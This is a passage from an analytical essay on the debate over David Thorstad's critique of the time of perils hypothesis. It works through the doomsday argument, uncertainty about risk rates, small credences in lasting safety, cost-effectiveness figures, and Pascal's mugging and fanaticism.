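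The older argument is easier to put into numbers. About 117 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that ten billion more are born every century, and that humanity will last either four more centuries or 10,000 more centuries. Someone who thinks of themselves as a random person among all who will ever live should consider being born this early about 600 times as likely if the future is short. If they first thought both futures equally likely, they should now give the long one less than a 0.2% chance.

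The doomsday argument is perhaps the best argument from priors alone for expecting the danger to last, but philosophers strongly disagree about whether it works. One common reply is that a person's existence is evidence for a long future, because a larger total population offers more chances to exist. In the simplest version of this reply, that evidence exactly cancels the effect of the doomsday argument, and the person should return to even odds. The argument also doesn't depend on technology, so a Roman in the year 100 could have used it to conclude that humanity was unlikely to last much longer, yet humanity has lasted more than nineteen centuries since.

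### Who has to prove what?

In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad said that "all of the disagreement is about priors". He and his opponents usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence for claims like the time of perils hypothesis. He then calls the claims crazy, they call them plausible, and neither side has any reasons left to give. Thorstad often says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but when Pierson and Gibert asked him what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he meant that it is implausible. The slogan therefore cannot settle who bears the burden of proof, because only someone who already finds the hypothesis implausible will agree that it needs extraordinary evidence.

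Claims of lasting high risk need evidence too. Risk can stay at 20% per century for ten centuries only if, for as long as humanity survives, defenders never gain a lasting advantage, nobody establishes an institution that can control the danger, and dangerous inventions keep coming or stay dangerous. Each of these is possible, and the history of nuclear weapons makes some of them fairly plausible. But anyone who predicts them is making a claim about the distant future, just as Ord is when he predicts safety. Constant risk is not more likely just because it is the easiest assumption to put into a formula.

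The burden of proof therefore depends on what someone is trying to establish. Longtermists who claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value have to support every important part of that claim, including the fall in risk if they are pessimists. If they fail, Thorstad can fairly say that they have not made their case, but to claim that the value is not astronomical, he would need reasons to believe that risk will not fall. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made a similar complaint in reply to Thorstad's blog post. He said that, as he remembered it, the published article argued only that the case for the time of perils hypothesis was inconclusive, not that its probability was negligible. He also thought the hypothesis was much more credible than the future full of Christmas carols.

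Thorstad's idea of sufficient support partly reflects the standards of his profession. He told Pierson and Gibert that philosophers should debate in journals, and that he would respond to the argument about AI if someone wrote it up properly. The longest version he could recall was a forum comment of a paragraph or two. By then Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had published *AGI and Lock-in*, which is far longer, though not in a journal.

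A philosopher can reasonably require a journal article before answering an argument, but publication is a poor guide to probability because it does not make the argument more likely to be right. A charity with money to spend also cannot wait for either side to prove its case. Whatever it does, it relies on some judgment of how likely lasting safety is compared with lasting danger, and even a small chance of safety may be enough to change its decision.

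## Uncertainty about future risk and small chances of lasting safety

Some longtermists think they can answer Thorstad without knowing what would make risk fall. They argue that our uncertainty about how high existential risk is gives us a reason to expect less danger in later centuries, if humanity survives that long. They add that even a small chance of lasting safety may be enough to answer him, because the future it would protect is so large.

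### Why survivors should expect less danger

Suppose existential risk is constant but nobody knows the rate, which is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% per century. The best estimate of the risk this century is then about 10%. Humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries at the higher rate and a 99.9% chance at the lower one, so anyone alive after that should be fairly confident in the lower rate.

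| Centuries survived | Chance that the rate is 20% | Estimated risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The estimated rate falls because each century of survival is further evidence for the lower rate, but the true rate stays the same. Compounding the average rate of 10% per century would give humanity about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a hundred centuries. The correct figure is almost 50%, because humanity would almost certainly last that long at the lower rate.

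The economist Martin Weitzman made the same point about discount rates in 1998. Suppose an economist is unsure whether to discount future benefits at 1% or 5% a year. Over 400 years, a benefit keeps about 2% of its value at the lower rate and practically none at the higher one. The average of those two results corresponds to an effective rate of about 1.2%, far below the midpoint of 3%. The further ahead the economist looks, the closer the effective rate gets to 1%.

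In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall applies this reasoning to extinction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If Stern's figure and one ten times lower are equally credible, humanity has about an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Compounding the average of the two rates would give only 0.4%.

A commenter on Thorstad's working paper compared his models to a forecast that a basketball team will win 30% of its games. If the team wins more than half, it was probably better than forecast rather than repeatedly lucky. Similarly, a civilization that has survived eighty centuries probably did not face a 20% risk in each of them.

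This argument is correct but limited. If per-century risk means the probability that people should assign to a catastrophe, it will fall for survivors even if nothing makes the world safer. But the astronomical value thesis is about the value of reducing risk now, and a falling estimate can leave that value unchanged.

### Danger in one world, a long future in another

In the example with two possible rates, the future has an expected value of about 5,000v, where v is the value of one century like this one, compared with 4v if the rate is certain to be 20%. The estimated risk this century is still 10%. Because the risk is high and the future's expected value is so large, reducing the risk seems enormously valuable.

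In the Simple Model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v whatever the rate of risk is, so it must also be worth 0.1v to someone who doesn't know the rate.

Multiplying the average risk reduction by the average value of survival overstates the value of the cut, because nearly all the risk it removes is in the dangerous world and nearly all the value is in the safe one. On average, the cut adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, and survival has an expected value of about 5,600v. Multiplying these gives 56v, which is more than 500 times too high. A participant in the forum discussion described this mistake as borrowing the risk reduction from one kind of world and the long future from another.

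The gap between the value of the future and the value of the cut can even be infinite. Suppose that every constant rate between zero and 100% per century is equally likely. By Laplace's reasoning, the estimated risk after N centuries of survival is then 1/(N + 2). A commenter on Chappell (2025), *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, noted that risk falling roughly as 1/N gives the future infinite expected value. The commenter withdrew an earlier objection, that taking lasting safety seriously means giving an implausibly tiny chance to extinction in some far-off century, because a decline as slow as 1/N is not implausible. But if the true rate is constant and only the estimate declines, a 10% cut is still worth 0.1v, whatever that rate is. If the risk itself declined as 1/N, the same cut would be worth far more, like the 43v on the slowest of the declining paths in the discussion of wealth.

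Growth in value partly changes this result. If value grows linearly, a 10% cut in existential risk is worth 0.5v if the risk is 20% and 1,000v if it is 0.01%, so it is worth about 500v to someone who thinks the two equally likely. If value grows quadratically, the cut is worth about 10 million v to the same person, and almost all of that comes from the possibility that the risk is already 0.01%. Growth can therefore support the astronomical value thesis for people who are unsure about pessimism, but it supports the thesis much less for someone who is sure that the risk today is 20%.

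Rendall's point that some suspected dangers may not exist has a similar limit. If nobody can ever build superintelligent AI, it will never threaten humanity, and a decent chance of this makes a long future more likely. But if it can't be built, money spent on making it safe would protect nobody from extinction.

A convinced pessimist thinks every possible world is dangerous now and is uncertain only about later centuries. Weitzman's argument is very powerful in this case. Suppose risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 1%, 0.01% or one in a million per century, with equal odds. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 5,400v, but averaging the three later rates first would give less than 5v. The value is high because this time the cut removes the same amount of risk in every world, including the one with the longest future.

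Shulman used Weitzman's result this way in his reply to Thorstad. For the reasons on his list, he thought humanity had a better than even chance of reaching a robustly safe condition if it survived the next few centuries. A 50% chance of lasting safety keeps half the value of certain safety, whereas a constant 20% risk removes nearly all of it. Shulman concluded that Thorstad's argument requires far more than 99% confidence that humanity will never become safe. Uncertainty therefore makes a possible fall in risk much more important, but people still need some reason to think that a fall is possible.

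### How much credence is enough?

If risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to one in a million per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000v by Thorstad's time of perils formula. Someone who gives this future a 1% chance should value the cut at about 160v. At one chance in 100,000, this future adds 0.16v, which is more than the 0.1v the cut is worth if risk never falls.

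The table shows how much a possible fall in risk adds to the value of the same cut, depending on how low the risk falls, how fast value grows afterward, and how likely the whole scenario is.

| Post-peril risk per century | Growth in value after the perils | Certain | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | None | 160v | 1.6v | 0.0016v | Almost nothing |
| One in a million | None | 16,000v | 160v | 0.16v | Almost nothing |
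| One in 100 million | None | 1.6 million v | 16,000v | 16v | 0.0016v |
| 0.01% | Linear | 1.6 million v | 16,000v | 16v | 0.0016v |
| One in a million | Linear | 16 billion v | 160 million v | 160,000v | 16v |
| 0.01% | Quadratic | 32 billion v | 320 million v | 320,000v | 32v |

A 1% credence is therefore enough in some rows but not in others. If post-peril risk is 0.01% and value never grows, a 1% chance adds only 1.6v. With quadratic growth, even a one-in-a-billion chance adds more. A longer perilous period also reduces the value of a small chance of safety. If the period lasts ten centuries instead of two, a 1% chance that risk falls to one in a million is worth 27v instead of 160v.

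The larger numbers require more than a fall in risk. At a risk of one in 100 million per century, humanity would last ten billion years on average, but Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life in some 500 million years, so people would have to live elsewhere. Quadratic growth would make a century worth 100 million v after a million years, which seems hard to achieve on one planet. The credence in these rows must therefore include the chance that people settle space and make good use of it.

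The cost per year of life gives a clearer standard. For the $250 billion biosecurity project discussed earlier, it is between about $35 and $99 if risk is certain to fall to 0.01% after two centuries. If that fall has only a 1% chance, and risk otherwise stays at 20%, the cost rises to between about $3,200 and $9,000. Thorstad puts the cost for the best health charities at about $100.

Suppose instead that risk might fall to one in a million, and that ten billion people would live in every century until extinction. The project would then match the health charities if someone gave this future a credence of about 0.2% to 0.6%. At 1%, it would cost about $22 to $63 per year of life. These figures depend on rough guesses about biological risk and what the money would achieve, but they suggest that credences of around 1% can change a practical decision, while credences of one in a million usually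 won't unless the future is much larger than this.

### One credible model

Chappell's main complaint is that critics of longtermism choose the model they find most plausible and calculate the value of reducing risk from that model alone. A model can deserve 99% credence and still determine very little of the expected value if the remaining 1% includes a vast future. Chappell concludes that anyone arguing that the expected stakes are low must show that high-stakes models are vanishingly improbable.

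He points to the abstract of Thorstad's working paper, which calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concludes that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. "Probably false" is too weak to support that conclusion, because a claim with a 10% chance of being true is also probably false, and the table shows that 10% could be enough to make reducing risk overwhelmingly important. But in the 2022 forum discussion, Thorstad agreed that on many assumptions, a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would give risk reduction astronomical value. He later told Chappell that his academic readers already understand expected value and can decide for themselves how improbable the hypothesis is.

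Chappell also draws on a 2010 paper by Ord and colleagues about very small probabilities. When an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is mistaken may matter more than the number it produces. Suppose someone calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting safety, but the calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error, and correcting that error would raise the answer to 1%. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. This possibility of error is a good reason to distrust a very low prior that depends on one way of counting possible futures.

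Chappell's earlier post *X-risk agnosticism* applies the same caution to existential risk today. He thinks anything from 0.1% to 5% this century is reasonable and leans toward 1%. This agnosticism about present risk lowers the value of acting but doesn't eliminate it. His best guess about the far future is that risk will be low even without special protection, but he also gives some credence to a time of perils that ends when people spread across the stars or when aligned AI improves defense more than attack. If the risk is 1% in each of two perilous centuries and one in a million per century afterward, a 10% cut is worth about 990v, so a 1% credence in this future makes the cut worth about 10v.

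Rendall is more optimistic about lasting safety. He thinks it reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance to something that ensures humanity's long-term survival, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development. He cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to people surviving for a billion years. When a commenter asked why he had chosen 5%, Rendall replied that it was his subjective judgment, that he was fairly confident 0.5% was too low, and that he was open to a figure above 10%. If safety began after two centuries and then lasted a billion years, a 5% credence would make a 10% cut in risk worth about 8,000v, though this large value depends on Rendall's subjective estimate.

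Rendall also argues that longtermism doesn't depend entirely on preventing extinction. Nuclear war might destroy civilization but leave survivors whose descendants live on for a very long time before an asteroid or supervolcano kills them. Greenhouse gases could make their lives worse, and some policies will affect other species for thousands of years whether or not people survive. Thorstad's models leave out everything that happens after a catastrophe, which limits what they can show about longtermism as a whole. But Rendall's argument gives no reason to think existential risk will fall, and it doesn't support the claim that reducing that risk has astronomical value.

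The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues most bluntly that small chances of lasting safety matter, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The post answers Thorstad's paper on the three mistakes, titled *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in its 2024 version. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of ever being able to bring existential risk close to zero, and that after averting one catastrophe it has only a 10% chance of avoiding every other catastrophe before that point. Together these doubts make averting the first catastrophe 100 times less valuable. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^52 lives, so the post argues that a factor of 100 hardly matters.

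At 20% risk per century, a 10% chance of avoiding the other dangers corresponds to about ten more perilous centuries, so the blogger's assumptions about how long the danger lasts are not wildly generous. Nearly all of the result comes from the blogger's much more generous assumptions about how large the future could be.

The post adds that a civilization could create enormous value even if it died out within 10,000 years, for example by running vast numbers of happy digital minds. Risk would not have to fall for this to happen. If risk stays at 20% per century, a 1% chance that every later century will be worth a million times as much as this one makes a 10% cut in this century's risk worth about 800v.

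Tarsney handles this uncertainty more carefully. He asks whether the importance of the future grows faster than people's ability to influence it shrinks. Evidence from forecasting is discouraging, since even experts often predict poorly a few years ahead, and accuracy declines further out. Tarsney concentrates on attempts to move the world into a better state that persists. Such an attempt has great value only if the better state matters, people can make it more likely, and it would last. The worse state must also last, since otherwise the world would have recovered anyway. Extinction easily meets this last condition, but a civilization saved from it may soon end for another reason.

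Tarsney compares two models, one in which people settle space and value eventually grows with the cube of time, and one in which they stay on Earth and growth stops. Where the facts are uncertain, he deliberately leans toward assumptions unfavorable to longtermism. He finds that uncertainty about the models and their numbers substantially strengthens the expected-value case for longtermism, but also makes it more dependent on small probabilities of extreme outcomes.

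Thorstad's figures for cubic growth show how a small chance of low risk can account for nearly all the expected value of reducing risk. A 10% cut in risk is worth 60.5v at a constant risk of 20% and about 75 billion v at 0.02%. Someone who assigns 99.9% probability to the higher rate and 0.1% to the lower one should value the cut at about 75 million v, of which only about 60v comes from the 20% rate.

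### How doubts add up

Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that longtermists can't answer every doubt by saying that a small probability is enough, because each time they do, they give up part of the enormous value they started with. He calls his strategy "shedding zeroes".

In the earlier forum discussion, Thorstad supposed that the best work on the far future seems 10^15 times as valuable as the best work on present problems. If the time of perils hypothesis has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, this advantage falls to 10^10. It might fall by another factor of 10 because other ethical theories give less weight to the far future, and by another because the future may turn out badly. Thorstad suggested that uncertainty about the time of perils alone might reduce the advantage by a factor of between 10^3 and 10^10. Longtermism could survive these reductions, but he thinks it would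 have little room left for further doubts.

He is right that small probabilities multiply, but a doubt removes a zero, dividing the estimate by ten, only if the disputed claim has a 10% chance of being true. If ten claims each have even odds, doubting them all removes about three zeros, not ten. The claims may also be correlated. If aligned AI made humanity safe, for instance, it would probably also make space settlement easier, so someone who discounts heavily for both may be counting the same doubt twice.

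The effect of the strategy also depends on how large the estimated benefit is to begin with. If risk falls to one in a million per century after two centuries, and ten billion people live in every century until extinction, the biosecurity project beats the health charities by a factor of between about 160 and 450. A further reduction of two or three orders of magnitude would wipe out that advantage. That scenario implies about 10^16 future lives, whereas Bostrom's figure of 10^52 is 36 orders of magnitude larger.

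In a passage that Chappell quotes, Hilary Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists think the best work on the far future is at most ten times as valuable as a standard near-term benchmark, while others put the ratio at 10,000 or more. On the lower estimates, a tenfold reduction in the value of far-future work would eliminate its advantage over the benchmark. Chappell suspects that these estimates come from people who use a single best-guess model and give almost no credence to models in which the stakes are far higher.

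Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, doing what is best for the far future takes priority over people's personal interests, as long as it breaks no serious moral rule. Thorstad points out that a slight advantage in expected value would not be enough for this argument. Work to improve the far future would have to remain far better than the alternatives after accounting for all the doubts.

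### A fall that doesn't last

Thorstad also thinks that people who say they give the hypothesis a small probability often don't specify which version they mean. In the forum discussion, he contrasted two versions. In the first, risk drops by four orders of magnitude within 200 years and never rises again. In the second, it drops just as far but sometimes returns to its present level. He thinks that in a world without superintelligent AI, the second is easier to believe, because people will invent more dangerous technologies and future leaders will also take reckless risks.

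As the earlier example showed, recurring dangerous periods greatly reduce the value of safety. If two centuries with 20% risk each follow every hundred safe ones, a 10% cut in risk now is worth only about 4.5v, even if the risk in between is one in a million. If the dangerous centuries return only once every million years, the same cut is worth about 435v, compared with 16,000v if they never return. Making the quiet centuries safer would barely help, since humanity would almost certainly die out in one of the dangerous ones.

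But a longtermist can use Chappell's argument again here. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to some kind of steep fall in risk, and thinks that nine times out of ten it would be followed by a flare-up every hundred centuries. That still leaves a 0.1% chance of a permanent fall, which alone adds 16v to the value of the cut. In this example, Thorstad's objection reduces the added value by about a factor of ten. The reduction would be far larger if the chance that a steep fall would be permanent were much lower than one in ten. Thorstad gives reasons to think it is lower, but doesn't estimate by how much.

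### Earning a credence

Thorstad's deeper objection is that people can easily invent possibilities with vast stakes. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A common reply is that some other god might punish believers, which would reverse the advice. Listing more gods on each side doesn't settle the dispute, so the two sides have to argue about which gods are more likely to exist.

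If it is acceptable to assume a 1% chance of lasting safety without argument, it is equally acceptable to assume a 1% chance that a surviving humanity creates suffering on an enormous scale. Chappell agrees that a chance of a terrible outcome could cancel a comparable chance of a good one, but doubts that anyone can show the terrible outcomes to be equally credible. A commenter added that many smaller losses could also bring the total down, so no single bad outcome has to match the good one.

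David Mathers, another commenter on Thorstad's post, gave a useful reason to treat lasting safety differently from an arbitrary story about the future. People generally don't want humanity to die out and will try to prevent it, and he expects this motive to stay common for a very long time. Almost nobody has a similar motive to bring about Thorstad's future of endless Christmas carols. Mathers was still unsure whether Thorstad was wrong to give the time of perils an extremely low probability.

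People's motives for reducing risk make lasting safety more likely, but they don't establish how much more likely. People have wanted to abolish war for centuries without managing it. A credence near Rendall's 5% must therefore rest on evidence that clean air, better institutions or aligned AI can do what people want them to do. Thorstad is right to ask for that evidence. But people who lack conclusive evidence need not adopt a credence of less than one in a million, which is where Thorstad would expect someone who has heard no argument to start.

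### When tiny probabilities decide

In this debate, fanaticism is the view that any chance, however small, of a good enough outcome is better than the certainty of a modest one. Anyone who maximizes expected value and places no upper limit on how good outcomes can be must accept this. The standard objection describes a mugger who promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for a wallet today. However little the victim trusts him, the mugger can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

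A 1% credence in lasting safety doesn't by itself lead to fanaticism. With a perilous period of two centuries, a 10% cut in a 20% risk has a 1.6% chance of making the difference between extinction and lasting safety if the hypothesis is true. With 1% credence in the hypothesis, the chance falls to one in 6,250. People routinely take precautions against risks that small.

However, no single donor or project is likely to remove a tenth of all existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Suppose that averting it matters this much only if the time of perils hypothesis is true, and that each dollar is equally effective. The probability that the money makes the difference is then as follows.

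| Credence in the time of perils | $1 billion project | $1,000 donation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10^13 |
| One in a million | 1 in 10^11 | 1 in 10^17 |

Thinkers who would ignore probabilities below some threshold disagree about where to set it. *Epistemics (Part 10)* lists thresholds of around one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel and one in two quadrillion from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Every entry in the table falls below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds, but only the entry for a $1,000 donation at one-in-a-million credence falls below Monton's.

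Greaves and MacAskill reply that society often acts on small probabilities. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks a cyclist is fanatical for wearing a helmet. This shows that small probabilities can matter, but helmets are almost certain to save lives across many millions of rides. The time of perils hypothesis, if it is false, is false for every donor. A million donations would therefore raise the chance of averting a catastrophe without raising the chance that a long future would follow.

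Some of the longtermist replies require fanaticism. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* considers an action that reduces existential risk by one part in 10^20, and gives Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 lives a 0.01% chance of being right. The post then divides by 100 to account for other doubts, which leaves the action with one chance in 10^26 of securing those lives. That chance is about 50 billion times smaller than Monton's threshold, but the expected gain is still 10^26 lives.

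The post goes further and argues that any chance of infinite value would outweigh everything else. It defends this partly on the grounds that Thorstad seems to accept fanaticism for the sake of argument. A commenter replied that if one action has infinite expected value because of a remote possibility, every other action does too, since the possibility remains whatever people do. Infinite values then can't help people decide whether to spend money on existential risk or on malaria.

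The post argues more carefully that a vast future stops mattering only if its probability shrinks at least as fast as its value grows, and that nobody can be sure the probability shrinks that fast. That may be true, but the mugger can make the same argument about his promises. Another commenter noted that in ordinary life, the expected payoff from an offer often falls as the promised reward grows, and saw no reason why astronomical offers would differ.

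Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if people simply maximize expected value and are willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. But on some plausible views about the world, longtermist projects have higher expected value than the alternatives only because of those tiny probabilities, so people who reject fanaticism can reject the projects too.

Chappell also wants to avoid fanaticism. In *X-risk agnosticism*, he rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on existential risk, though he thinks even 0.001% would be far too little. He dismisses Pascal's mugger by giving the mugger's promise vanishingly small credence, which is also how Thorstad dismisses the strong version of the time of perils hypothesis. Chappell accepts that people may give a claim such low credence when they sincerely think it warranted, but he finds lasting safety far more believable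 than the mugger's promise.
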